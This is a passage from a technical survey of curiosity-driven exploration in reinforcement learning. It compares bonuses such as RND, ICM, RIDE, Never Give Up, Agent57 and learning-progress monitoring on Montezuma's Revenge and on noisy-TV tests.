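In this explanation, the bonus correctly marks these frames as rare. Randomness is not the cause, because the predictor could learn the frames if it were trained on enough of them. But a rare observation need not lead to new parts of the game, and RND cannot distinguish a dangerous jump that opens up new rooms from one that only looks unusual. A bonus based on exact visit counts would have the same weakness.

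### Two keys for the last two doors

To complete the first level, the player must save two of the four keys for the last two doors. The RND agent usually used its keys on doors that were easier to find, and rarely reached the last room with enough left. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh the immediate reward for using them early.

The discount factors help explain why. If the last two doors are 500 steps further on, the extrinsic discount factor of 0.999 reduces the value of the reward for opening one to 0.61 of what it would be now, and the agent may die on the way. Completing the level would bring further rewards, but an agent that has hardly ever done so has little experience to learn this from.

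The bonus could in principle supply the missing incentive, because the rooms beyond those doors are new. But the bonus is discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step, so one that is 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its value. With a factor of 0.999 it would count for 61 percent, but Burda and colleagues found that this setting lowered the score. The number of keys appears on the screen, so arriving in a late room with two keys is a new observation and earns some bonus. But the agent receives this bonus only after saving the keys, and the keys take up a small part of the image.

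Burda and colleagues describe this as the difference between local and global exploration. Local exploration means trying out the consequences of short-term decisions, such as whether to touch an object or avoid it, and they consider the RND bonus sufficient for that. Global exploration requires coordinating decisions over a long time, which they say the method cannot do.

*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) describes another obstacle to global exploration besides keys, known as detachment. An agent explores part of the way into a new area, uses up some of the bonus there, wanders elsewhere and never returns. The unexplored part is still new, but the bonus on the path to it has faded, so nothing leads the agent there.

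Training a policy to maximize RND's error may be more of a problem than the error itself. Mhammedi and Cohan used the same error to choose which saved game positions to continue from, and only afterwards trained a policy on the best routes found. Their agents averaged 196,312 points with sticky actions. Unlike the 2018 agents, they could return to a saved position at any time during training.

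## Fair comparisons and agents that combine the two methods, 2019 to 2026

RND's 2018 scores came from a new bonus, a new way of combining returns and about 20 times as many frames as the pseudo-count agents had used. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the bonus by testing several bonuses with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of play. The paper appeared at a conference in 2020 and is the full version of a 2019 workshop paper, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*. Around the same time, other researchers began building agents that use inverse-dynamics features for one purpose and RND for another.

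### Four bonuses on one learning algorithm

The shared algorithm was Rainbow, an improved version of DQN. It stores past experience and most often replays the transitions whose outcomes it estimated badly. Taïga and colleagues gave it one of four bonuses: ICM, RND, pseudo-counts with CTS (the simple density model of 2016), or pseudo-counts with PixelCNN (a neural density model).

Two other agents had no bonus. One used ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action 1 percent of the time once training was under way. The other used NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights and learns how much to add. All agents played with sticky actions, and the researchers tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge. The table gives average scores on that game over five runs.

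| Exploration method | 50 million frames | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 2,790 | 5,189 | 5,199 |
| Pseudo-counts (CTS) | 2,550 | 5,119 | 5,028 |
| Pseudo-counts (PixelCNN) | 2,529 | 4,365 | 4,652 |
| ICM | 1,161 | 2,450 | 2,796 |
| NoisyNets | 2,493 | 2,486 | 2,435 |
| ε-greedy | 553 | 780 | 780 |

RND finished 171 points ahead of the 2016 pseudo-counts, a negligible gap given five runs on a game where the score rises in large jumps. The choice of learning algorithm mattered more. In 2016, an agent with the same kind of pseudo-counts averaged 3,439 after 100 million frames. With Rainbow it averaged 5,119, though tuning may account for part of the gain.

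ICM did better than ε-greedy but only slightly better than NoisyNets. The best balance between its two losses was at the edge of the range the researchers tried, so a wider search might have improved its results. Sticky actions may also have hurt it, as they probably hurt the forward-model agent of 2018.

### The other games

The ranking on Montezuma's Revenge did not hold on the other six Atari games that researchers had classed as hard to explore. On Gravitar, ε-greedy exploration scored 1,999 and RND scored 1,246. On Venture, ε-greedy scored 1,592 and RND scored 1,555.

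On Venture, Rainbow reaches most of RND's score with occasional random actions, so the bonus seems less necessary than it did in 2018, when PPO alone scored zero and RND scored 1,859. Researchers had called these games hard because DQN failed on them with ε-greedy exploration, so the label depended partly on DQN.

Across all 60 games, each bonus raised some scores and lowered others by about as much. RND cut the score on Chopper Command from 12,578 to 2,675, and ICM cut Enduro from 2,153 to 32. CTS pseudo-counts raised Seaquest from 16,045 to 27,028 but scored zero on Elevator Action, where ε-greedy reached 75,946. Only NoisyNets improved on ε-greedy exploration over the whole set. Methods that did well on Montezuma's Revenge tended to do worse elsewhere.

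One possible reason is the tuning, since a bonus large enough for Montezuma's Revenge may distract the agent in a game that needs little exploration. Taïga and colleagues retuned CTS and RND on five other games, most of them easy to explore. This improved scores on those five but made little difference to the rest. For RND, they ended up with the same bonus weight as before, which was the smallest in the new search, so an even smaller one might have suited the easy games better.

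Taïga and colleagues also extended some runs to 1 billion frames. On Montezuma's Revenge, only RND gained from the extra training. Scores on most of the hard games levelled off, and some fell. They suggest that the bonus may collapse once an agent can make no more progress, much as it did for the Super Mario agent of 2017.

### RND without its companion techniques

The RND agents in this comparison used only the bonus from the 2018 agents, without the separate value heads or the non-episodic return. Their discount factor was 0.99, whereas the 2018 agents had used 0.999 for the extrinsic reward.

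The score of 5,199 is therefore an estimate of what the RND bonus adds to a standard agent in 200 million frames, not a failed attempt to reproduce 8,152. The bonus adds about 4,400 points on Montezuma's Revenge, roughly as much as pseudo-counts add. The rest of RND's 2018 lead over pseudo-counts probably came from the companion techniques, the parallel games and the longer training. The workshop paper suggests that the companion techniques would help other bonuses too, but the experiments did not test this.

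Rainbow may also have narrowed the gaps. Taïga and colleagues point out that its replay method can partly replace a bonus. If an agent reaches a rare reward once, Rainbow can learn from that transition many times, so the agent has less need for a bonus that sends it back. A simpler learning algorithm might benefit more from the same bonus.

### RIDE: a bonus for changing the scene

Montezuma's Revenge has the same rooms in every episode. *RIDE* (Raileanu and Rocktäschel, 2020) studied procedurally generated mazes that change every episode, so an agent rarely sees the same state in more than one episode. When nearly every state is new, a novelty bonus is nearly the same everywhere and doesn't guide the agent's exploration.

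RIDE trains an encoder with both of ICM's losses but does not use the forward model's error as the bonus. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

i = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′),

where N(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited s′ in the current episode, including this visit.

The numerator measures how much the features changed. When the agent opens a door for the thousandth time, the forward model predicts the result, so ICM gives almost no bonus. RIDE still gives a bonus, because the features before and after differ as much as they did the first time. In mazes with seven rooms, trained RIDE agents received an average bonus of 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. ICM's averages for the same actions were nearly equal, at 0.0055, 0.0056 and 0.0052.

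The denominator stops the agent from repeating one large change. When Raileanu and Rocktäschel removed it, the agent went back and forth between two states and visited at most ten different states per episode, compared with about 100 for the full method. An agent rewarded only by the episodic count solved none of the tasks, so RIDE needs both parts.

In mazes with twelve rooms, RIDE reached the goal in the farthest room within 100 million frames. By then, an agent with a count-based bonus had explored about half of the maze, and the RND and ICM agents were still in the first two rooms. Much of this difference came from the changing layouts. In a fixed maze with ten rooms and no extrinsic reward, RND reached the ninth room and ICM the sixth. When the maze changed every episode, RND reached only the third room and ICM the second.

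Raileanu and Rocktäschel also repeated two of ICM's original tests. On the sparse VizDoom task, ICM and RIDE learned to find the vest, while RND, a count-based method and an agent without a bonus failed in the same training time. The first level of Super Mario Bros. was less demanding than it had seemed, since an agent trained only on the game's reward did about as well as the curious agents. Adding ICM's bonus to that reward slowed learning and lowered the final score.

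### A ball that changes colour

To test RIDE against noise, Raileanu and Rocktäschel put a ball in a maze with seven rooms. Whenever the agent took a particular action, the ball changed to a random colour. RIDE still solved the task, but the count-based agent needed more training, and ICM performed worse because the ball attracted the agent.

The researchers credit RIDE's features for its resistance, because training does not reward them for encoding what the agent cannot influence. This argument holds for passive noise, but here the agent's own action changes the colour. Inverse-dynamics training then rewards keeping the colour in the features, as the example of the ring with a button showed.

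The episodic count is a more likely explanation, because these mazes have only six colours. If the agent stands still and changes the colour 60 times, each colour comes up about ten times, and by then the bonus for a change has fallen to about 1/√10, or 32 percent, of its initial value. With thousands of colours, almost every change would produce a state new to that episode, and the count would barely reduce the bonus. The ball is therefore an easier test than a television with many channels.

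The exact count fails for the same reason when a clock is on the screen, because no two states are ever identical. Henaff, Raileanu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, replaced it with a measure that takes account of similarity. Their bonus is

i = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s),

where φ again gives inverse-dynamics features. The matrix C starts each episode as λI, a small constant times the identity matrix, and the agent adds φφᵀ to it for every state it visits.

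If every state has a one-hot feature vector, the bonus is 1/(λ + n) after n visits, so it depends only on the visit count. Otherwise, visits to one state also lower the bonus for states with similar features. With the earlier vectors A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6) and λ = 1, both states start with a bonus of 1. After nine visits to A, the bonus for A is 0.1, and the bonus for B, which the agent has not visited, is 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.36, or about 0.42. With an exact count, the bonus for B would still be 1. A clock affects this bonus only as far as the features encode it.

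### Never Give Up: a memory for each episode

RIDE took its features from ICM and did without RND. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, used both. They wanted a bonus that would not run out. Never Give Up (NGU) therefore makes most of its bonus available again at the start of each episode. It computes the bonus as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current frame into a vector of features. It learns from the inverse loss alone, without ICM's forward loss.
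2. The agent stores the features of every frame in an episodic memory, which it empties at the start of each episode.
3. It finds the ten stored vectors nearest to the current one and gives each a similarity K = ε/(d²/m + ε). Here d is the distance to the stored vector, m is a running average of such squared distances, and ε is 0.001. An exact copy gets a similarity of 1, and a vector at a typical distance gets about 0.001.
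4. It adds up the ten similarities, which gives an approximate visit count n. The episodic bonus is 1/(√n + 0.001).
5. It multiplies the result by a factor α = 1 + (RND error − average error)/standard deviation, limited to between 1 and 5.

The episodic bonus is about 0.32 if the memory holds ten exact copies of the current features, and about 9.9 if the ten nearest vectors are all at a typical distance. An RND error two standard deviations above average triples the bonus.

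The factor α can't fall below 1, so RND can raise the bonus for frames that are rare over the whole of training but never lowers it. A room that the agent has visited in a thousand earlier episodes still earns the full episodic bonus the first time the agent enters it in a new episode.

A bonus that never fades would keep distracting the agent from the game's score. Badia and colleagues dealt with this by training 32 policies in a single network, each with its own weight on the bonus, from 0 to 0.3. They report the score of the policy with weight 0, which tries only to maximise the game's reward but can still benefit from what the network learns while the other policies explore.

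The base algorithm was R2D2, which collects experience from 256 copies of the game and has a recurrent network. The recurrence matters because the bonus depends on where the agent has already been in the episode, which the current screen doesn't show.

### A maze with flickering walls

Badia and colleagues tested the features in the Random Disco Maze, a grid of 21 by 21 cells with a new layout in every episode. At every step, each piece of wall takes one of five colours at random. A maze with 100 pieces of wall would have about 10^70 possible colourings, so the agent practically never sees the same frame twice. The agent received no extrinsic reward, and walking into a wall ended the episode.

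With inverse-dynamics features, the agent explored each branch of the maze as far as it could, then turned back and tried another. When the researchers replaced the trained encoder with a random one, the agent learned only to avoid the walls, as did an ordinary RND agent. Both agents could keep producing new frames by moving back and forth between two cells, so they had no reason to go further.

This is the clearest early demonstration that RND can fail on passive noise and that inverse-dynamics features can filter it out. The result is a little surprising because NGU's encoder has no forward loss, and in the earlier example of a position and a random pixel, only the forward loss trained the encoder to drop the pixel. NGU adds a small penalty on large weights in the network that infers actions, which may have a similar effect, and the limited space in the feature vector may also help. The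 maze does not test action-triggered noise, because the colours did not depend on the agent's actions.

### What the memory and RND each add

Badia and colleagues' comparison of agents on Atari shows how much each part contributes. All the agents used the same version of R2D2 and played 35 billion frames, about 18 years of continuous play. The scores are averages of three runs.

| Bonus | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
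|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| RND only | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| Episodic memory only | 3,000 | 7,700 | 40,500 |
| Both (NGU) | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, RND alone did as well as the full combination, and the memory alone added little. R2D2, like Rainbow, is a strong learning algorithm with prioritised replay, so the large gain from RND shows that the bonus still helps on this game even with such replay. On Private Eye, RND alone lowered the score, which agrees with the mixed results that Taïga and colleagues found outside Montezuma's Revenge.

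The pattern was the opposite on Pitfall!, where only agents with the episodic memory earned a positive score. NGU was the first agent to do so without demonstrations, hand-made features or control over the game's state. It visited an average of 46 rooms per episode and had to cross 14 rooms to reach the first reward.

RND added little on Pitfall! and slowed learning. A single-policy version of NGU scored an average of 9,400 with RND and 15,200 without it, though the runs varied widely. Badia and colleagues suggest three reasons. Many rooms look alike, so a new room earns little extra bonus. The screen shows a timer, which makes familiar rooms look new. RND also tends to draw agents to dangerous objects, and Pitfall! has many of them.

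The Private Eye scores exaggerate the difference between agents. Once an agent has about 40,000 points, only two large rewards remain, each worth around 30,000. The gap between 40,500 and 100,000 therefore comes from finding those two rewards, not from steadily better play.

### Rooms, keys and the features

Earlier theoretical work had shown that the inverse loss allows an encoder to merge places that an agent needs to tell apart. Badia and colleagues tested how much information NGU's features retained on Montezuma's Revenge by training linear models to predict the player's position and room from them. The error in position was less than 10 percent of its range. The predicted room was wrong a little over 20 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for random guesses. Inferring an action does not require knowing the room, so the encoder kept much more information than its loss required.

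The number of keys seems to have been harder to recover. To find out what better features would achieve, Badia and colleagues gave a single-policy agent the player's position, the room, the level and the number of keys, all read from the game's memory. Its average score rose to nearly 15,000, and three of five runs reached the second level.

In the same experiments, the agent emptied its episodic memory only after every third episode. If it used its keys on certain doors in the first episode, it earned a smaller bonus for making the same choices in the next two. By the end of training, it averaged 14,660 points in the first episode after each memory reset and 34,040 in the third, when it consistently reached the second level. It used a different combination of keys and doors in each of the three episodes.

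This offers a way around a problem that RND failed to solve in 2018, when its agents spent their keys on the nearest doors. The agent only needs a reason to try something different from last time, and doesn't have to work out in advance that it should save two keys. With learned features, however, the agent did not vary its choice of doors, presumably because the features encoded the number of keys it held too weakly.

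The score-maximising policy also failed to learn everything the exploring policies had discovered. On Montezuma's Revenge, the policy with the largest weight on the bonus averaged 16,800 points, compared with 10,400 for the policy with no weight on it. Scoring above 16,000 requires reaching the second level, which depends on saving keys, and the reward for saving them comes so late that the score-maximising policy did not learn to do it.

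### Agent57

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) kept NGU's bonus and changed how the agent learns from it. Agent57 was the first agent to exceed the average human score on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. NGU had exceeded it on 51.

The first change was to estimate the returns from the game and from the bonus with two separate networks, an idea close to RND's two value heads. The researchers illustrated the advantage with a room where picking up a coin ends the episode. A policy that maximizes the game's reward should go straight to the coin, while one that maximizes the bonus should avoid it and visit every other cell. With one shared network, the reward-maximizing policy failed more often as the weight on the bonus grew. Separate networks made it much more reliable.

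The second change was in how the agent chooses a policy. NGU collects the same amount of experience with each of its 32 policies, even in games where most of them are useless. Agent57 chooses one at the start of each episode, usually favouring those with high recent scores but still trying others. The policies also differ in their discount factors, which now go up to 0.9999, so the agent can choose how much to explore and how far to look ahead in each game. The third change was to train the recurrent network on sequences twice as long.

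An agent with a similar way of choosing among discount factors, but no curiosity reward, beat the human average on 54 of the 57 games. The exceptions were Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 3,000 and Agent57 scored 9,352; Pitfall!, where it scored 0 and Agent57 scored 18,756; and Private Eye, where Agent57 scored 79,716. For a strong agent, most of the case for adding a curiosity reward on Atari therefore comes from these three games.

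The changes did not help on Montezuma's Revenge. NGU with only the separate networks added averaged 11,540, more than Agent57, though the difference is within the variation between runs. Agent57's advantage is that it does reasonably well on every game with the same settings.

### The record on Montezuma's Revenge

The table lists average scores for agents that always play from the start of the game and use no demonstrations or hand-made features. The score of 10,070 is from Burda and colleagues' 2018 runs with 1,024 parallel games.

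| Agent | Average score | Frames | Sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow with pseudo-counts | 5,028 | 200 million | Yes |
| Rainbow with RND | 5,199 | 200 million | Yes |
| RND with PPO | 10,070 | 16 billion | Yes |
| R2D2 with RND | 10,400 | 35 billion | No |
| NGU | 10,400 | 35 billion | No |
| Agent57 | 9,352 | at least 78 billion on its slowest game | No |

NGU and Agent57 played without sticky actions, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the 2018 agents. Agent57's score is also its best average at any point in training, whereas RND's is an average at the end of training. The newer agents therefore had not clearly improved on RND in this game, even though they played more frames under easier conditions.

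BYOL-Explore (Guo and colleagues, 2022) returned to prediction error with a simpler design that has no inverse loss or random target network. Its bonus is the error in predicting its own learned features several steps ahead. A slowly changing copy of the encoder computes the target features. BYOL-Explore exceeded human scores on the ten Atari games that Guo and colleagues considered hardest to explore, including Montezuma's Revenge.

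Much higher scores have come from agents that do not have to start from the beginning each time. Go-Explore, introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It restores one of them, explores from there with random actions and adds anything new to the archive. Restoring saved situations avoids detachment because the agent can return to the edge of what it has explored. After exploring, Go-Explore trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably.

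Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points without knowledge of the game and more than 650,000 with features designed for it, such as the player's position and the number of keys. Its best result was nearly 18 million, compared with the human world record of 1.2 million. Raileanu and Rocktäschel object that the method assumes a deterministic environment or one that can return to an earlier state. Unlike a game emulator, a robot usually does not meet this condition.

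The 2026 agents of Mhammedi and Cohan, which averaged 196,312 on Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions, also restore saved positions. The human average of 4,753, which RND was celebrated for passing in 2018, is no longer much of a test for a new method. An agent's score on the game now depends far more on what the agent is allowed to do, above all whether it may return to a saved position, than on which novelty bonus it uses.

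## Tests with noise the agent can switch on, 2021 to 2026

RND does not predict the next observation, so researchers usually assumed that noise such as the television in the 2018 maze would not trap an agent using it. From 2021, several groups tested this by giving agents an action that replaces their view with something random. RND usually failed these tests, because a fixed target does not limit how many different inputs the agent can see.

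### A new picture is a new input

Suppose a television has N equally likely channels, each showing one fixed picture, and every picture has its own one-hot vector. In the one-hot example, each view of a picture multiplies its squared error by 0.81. Each of the first n views had a 1/N chance of showing the picture that comes up next, so the expected bonus for that picture is

(1 − 0.19/N)ⁿ × (its starting value).

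After 100 views, the bonus is about 15 percent of its starting value with 10 channels and 99.8 percent with 10,000. With 10,000 channels, it takes about 36,000 views to halve. A stretch of corridor the agent has crossed 100 times gives practically no bonus, so the agent does better by staying at the television.

Real pictures have features in common, so the predictor can generalise from one to another and the bonus can fall much sooner. Suppose each picture combines a part common to all pictures, with weight 0.8, and a part unique to it, with weight 0.6. After 100 different pictures, the predictor has learned the common part, and the average bonus for a picture it has never seen is about 37 percent of its starting value. The rest disappears only as the predictor learns the pictures one by one.

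### Photographs in Mario and Space Invaders

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, added an action to Super Mario Bros. and the Atari game Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images of animals and vehicles. Its training set has 50,000 images. At the one-hot rate, an agent would need about 180,000 views to halve the bonus.

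The agents learned from the bonus alone, and the researchers judged them by the game's reward, which in Mario is the distance covered. The researchers ran each method five times, using the original code and default settings for established methods. RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than methods that predict pixels when the agents had no extra action to switch on noise. When that action was available, a new agent that predicts both pixels and their variance did better than RND and inverse-dynamics features.

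Ensemble disagreement also failed in these games. This method trains several forward models and uses the variance of their predictions as the bonus. On a random outcome, all the models should learn to predict the same average, so their disagreement should disappear however many outcomes there are. But the models also take the current frame as input. If the agent chooses the extra action twice in a row, that frame is a photograph the models may never have seen, and they can disagree about what follows it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that RND and ensembles both fail when a trap contains many novel states. In Mario, the ensemble did considerably worse with random pixels than with photographs.

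The group also used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid mazes with rooms and doors. The noise replaced about half of the agent's observation with random values whenever the agent chose an action that otherwise did nothing. RND explored well without the noise and badly with it. Ensemble disagreement still worked with the noise, although it had failed in the two video games.

### Subtracting the expected noise

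Mavor-Parker and colleagues call their new agent an aleatoric mapping agent. Its forward model has two outputs for each pixel, a prediction μ of the next value and a variance v, which estimates how far off the prediction will be. The bonus is

i = ‖s′ − μ‖² − η × (sum of the variances),

where η sets how much of the expected noise to subtract. For each pixel, training minimises

(s′ − μ)²/v + λ ln v.

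A large v makes the first term smaller and the second larger. If the average squared error on the pixel is E, the total is smallest at v = E/λ.

For the coin, μ settles at 0.5 and E at 0.25. With λ = 1, v is also 0.25, and with η = 1 the average bonus is zero. With λ = 10, v is only 0.025, and 90 percent of the error from the noise stays in the bonus. With λ = 0.1, v is 2.5 and the bonus would be negative. The researchers used λ = 0.1 in MiniGrid and set negative bonuses to zero.

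Their tuning results broadly follow this pattern. The table shows how many new states the agent found in MiniGrid with η = 1.

| λ | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 92 |
| 1 | 85 | 5 |
| 10 | 44 | 3 |

In theory, λ = 1 should have been enough. The researchers found that MiniGrid's sparse observations lead the network to predict too little variance, which a smaller λ corrects. In Mario, with η = 2 and λ = 1, the agent reached a distance of 616 without the photographs and 715 with them. With λ = 10, it reached 1,092 without them and 451 with them. Subtracting variance may therefore remove some of the agent's useful bonus when there is no noise.

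The formula for v also has a more basic weakness. E is the average error from every cause, so v can grow to match an error that more data would remove, and the agent then loses the bonus for something it could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not guaranteed to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty cleanly, and that the variance estimate may be unreliable far from familiar data, where an exploring agent needs it most.

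### Traps that nobody added

An action that swaps the screen for a photograph is artificial, but ordinary games also contain actions with unpredictable results. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues trained ICM agents in DeepMind Lab's 3D mazes with the standard actions, which include firing a weapon. When rewards were very sparse, the agents learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition.

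In a maze without any reward, the ICM agents scored 72 on a measure of the area covered, averaged over 30 runs. Agents with no bonus, and so nothing to learn from, scored 191. Removing the firing action raised ICM's score to 87 and the no-bonus score to 217, so firing was only part of the problem. Based on videos, Savinov and colleagues suspect that without the firing action, the ICM agents stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view most.

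The Atari game Bank Heist contains another natural trap. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car moves to another maze, the banks reappear in random places. The player can also drop dynamite, and the forward model cannot predict when it will explode. An agent with inverse-dynamics features that learned from curiosity alone drove in and out of the mazes endlessly, dropping dynamite, according to *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the 2022 paper.

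The agent's score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but at the same point in training, the average area of the maze the car covered per episode fell sharply. When the researchers subtracted the predicted variance from the error in the same kind of features, the car covered more of the maze but scored poorly. The score was therefore a misleading measure of exploration in this test, because the trapped agent scored higher.

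The 2022 version repeated the coverage test with five runs per method instead of three. Agents that subtracted variance from pixel errors learned to avoid robbing banks, which kept the police from chasing them and made their episodes very long. Two of the five runs covered the maze extremely well, two did well and one stopped exploring. Coverage per episode favours long episodes, so these runs are weak evidence of efficient exploration.

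*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) measured exploration in Bank Heist by the game score. Its trapped agent, BYOL-Explore, which predicts its own learned features, scored badly. One trapped agent can therefore score well in this game while another scores badly, so the score is a poor measure of whether a method has avoided the trap.

### The same noise with and without a switch

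Jarrett and colleagues also compared passive and action-triggered noise directly. In a small maze without rewards, the agent saw only the 5 by 5 squares around it and had to get past four blocks. The researchers counted how many blocks it passed, in three runs for each of four settings:

- Without noise, RND got past all four blocks. It later lost interest because the maze was small and the bonus ran out.
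- When the blocks moved back and forth at random, RND still explored the whole maze, while BYOL-Explore hardly got beyond the first two blocks.
- When a layer of random pixels covered each frame with probability 0.25, RND did worse.
- When the random pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, RND did very badly, and BYOL-Explore chose that action endlessly.

In the third setting, three quarters of the frames are clean whatever the agent does, while in the fourth the agent can keep the noise on all the time. The random pixels are the same in both, so the difference comes from the agent's control over them. The moving blocks are much easier for RND because they have only a limited number of possible positions.

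The researchers' remedy, BYOL-Hindsight, adds a second network that takes the outcome as input and produces a vector z. The forward model then reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and z. For the coin, z can contain the result of the flip, so the error is zero. If z contained the whole outcome, however, the error would always be zero and the agent would get no bonus for anything new. To prevent this, training penalises z for containing information that depends on the state or the action. BYOL-Hindsight did as well with the triggered pixels as without noise.

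The same comparison on Montezuma's Revenge includes runs with and without sticky actions, a control that the 2018 experiments lacked. Without sticky actions, BYOL-Explore explored about as well as BYOL-Hindsight. With sticky actions and no reward from the game, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while BYOL-Hindsight found most of the rooms. Sticky actions alone can therefore severely impair exploration based on prediction error.

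With sticky actions, the game repeats actions whatever the agent does, but the agent can choose where to be when that happens, as the forward-model agent of 2018 did at the edge between two rooms. This counts against the argument by Mavor-Parker and colleagues that an agent cannot trap itself with sticky actions.

### Learning progress with an error model

Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress to deal with noise, but measuring it exactly was impractical. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) estimate it with two networks, a method they call learning progress monitoring. The method is close to Schmidhuber's 1991 system.

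The first network is a forward model that predicts the next observation. After each step, the agent computes ε, the logarithm of the model's mean squared error on that step, and stores it in a short queue. The second network, the error model g, learns from this queue to predict the error that the forward model made before its latest update. The bonus is

i = g(o, a) − ε,

where o is the current observation and a the action. It is positive when the updated model's error is lower than the error model predicts for the previous version.

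Suppose a television's pictures produce errors of 0.1 and 0.4 equally often, and the forward model can't improve. The logarithms of the errors average ln 0.2, so g is −1.61. The bonus is 0.69 after a picture with error 0.1 and −0.69 after one with error 0.4, so it averages zero. If an update instead halves the error on a predictable step, from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is ln 2, or 0.69. Once the model stops improving on that step, the bonus there falls to zero.

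Hou and colleagues prove that a bonus of this form is at least a constant times the information the agent gains about its model, and is zero when the agent gains none. They assume that the likelihood of the data depends on the model only through its mean squared error, and that the updated model fits the data at least as well as a typical plausible model. Because the theorem gives only a lower bound, it does not rule out a large bonus for a small gain, although they describe the bonus as a monotone indicator of information gain.

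They also prove that comparing the updated model with a single older model can give a negative bonus even when the agent has gained information. They therefore train an error model to predict an average instead of storing a copy of the old forward model.

### Digits, a maze and a car

The first test, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues had also used, was a prediction task without an agent. An image of a handwritten 0 is always followed by the same image, and an image of a 1 is followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. When the bonuses were based on learning progress, they were similar for both kinds of pair from the start and reached zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent's bonuses took about 400 steps to reach zero, and until then the random pairs received larger bonuses. An agent using that bonus would have been attracted to the noise early in training.

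Hou and colleagues then trained agents in a 3D maze with three rooms and 2,176 states, with the bonus as their only reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels at every step. In another, standing still replaced the view with a random CIFAR-10 photograph. Over ten runs, the learning-progress agent visited an average of 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other agent.

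Without noise, the best agent was EDT, which rewards states that would take many steps to reach from those already visited in the episode. It visited 1,276 states, while the learning progress agent visited about 1,269, judging by the reported averages. The learning progress agent thus did better with the noisy wall than without it. Noise is unlikely to help exploration, so the difference is probably due to variation between runs.

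In MountainCar, a simpler task, a car in a valley has to build up speed to climb out. The agent observes only the car's position and speed. The researchers gave the agent an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. They divided the possible states into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. The table gives averages over five runs.

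| Method | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 | 34.9 |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 | 63.6 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

EME is another method based on distances between states. Without noise, four of the competing methods covered more than learning progress did, and inverse-dynamics features almost matched the best of them. With noise, inverse-dynamics features came last, as expected, because the agent's own action triggers the noise.

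Some of these drops may have nothing to do with curiosity. An agent that sets the extra control at random freezes the car on about half its steps, so it explores less even if the noise does not attract it. With RND, training on the random numbers may also use up the bonus for states the car has never reached, because the numbers resemble real positions and speeds.

Under noise, learning progress led ensemble disagreement by 6 percentage points. This lead is also uncertain, because the standard deviation between runs was 14.6 points for learning progress and 5.0 for the ensemble.

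### Atari and Montezuma's Revenge

Hou and colleagues also tested agents in three Atari games, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Up'n Down, with and without an idle action that shows CIFAR-10 photographs. These agents received the game's reward as well as the bonus. Learning progress scored best in four of the six tests. With the photographs, its score was 3.9 percent lower in Space Invaders, 4.7 percent lower in Up'n Down and 0.3 percent higher in Ms. Pac-Man. EME scored best in Space Invaders without the photographs, but its score fell to zero with them.

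All three games give points often, so they require less exploration than Montezuma's Revenge. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, the learning-progress agent began to earn substantial rewards within 20 million steps, while RND needed 40 to 50 million. The learning-progress bonus had been shrinking, but it rose sharply when the agent entered a new area at about 20 million steps.

The researchers wrote their own version of Never Give Up for this test, and it earned no reward in 50 million steps. The original agents trained for 35 billion frames, so this failure does not show what the method can achieve. The RND agents of 2018 also trained for far longer than 50 million steps. The result suggests that an agent rewarded for learning progress can find the first rewards quickly, but not that it would reach a higher final score.

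Comparisons with other rival methods also depend on how the researchers set them up. In the 3D maze, every method's bonus had the same weight, although different kinds of bonus can differ greatly in size. In MountainCar, the aleatoric mapping agent had the lowest coverage even without noise, possibly because its settings did not suit the task. Its inventors had found that a poor choice of λ can make it useless in MiniGrid. In another MiniGrid task, where the agent must cross a room containing deadly lava, ICM did about as well as learning progress.

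Most of these experiments also used one artificial kind of noise, which replaced the agent's entire view. Mavor-Parker and colleagues give a more realistic example, in which a warehouse robot is distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. The other robot's movements would be partly predictable, so a curious agent would keep making some progress in predicting them. An agent rewarded for that progress might watch for a long time, but none of these tests measures how long.

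### Noise in a learned model of the world, 2026

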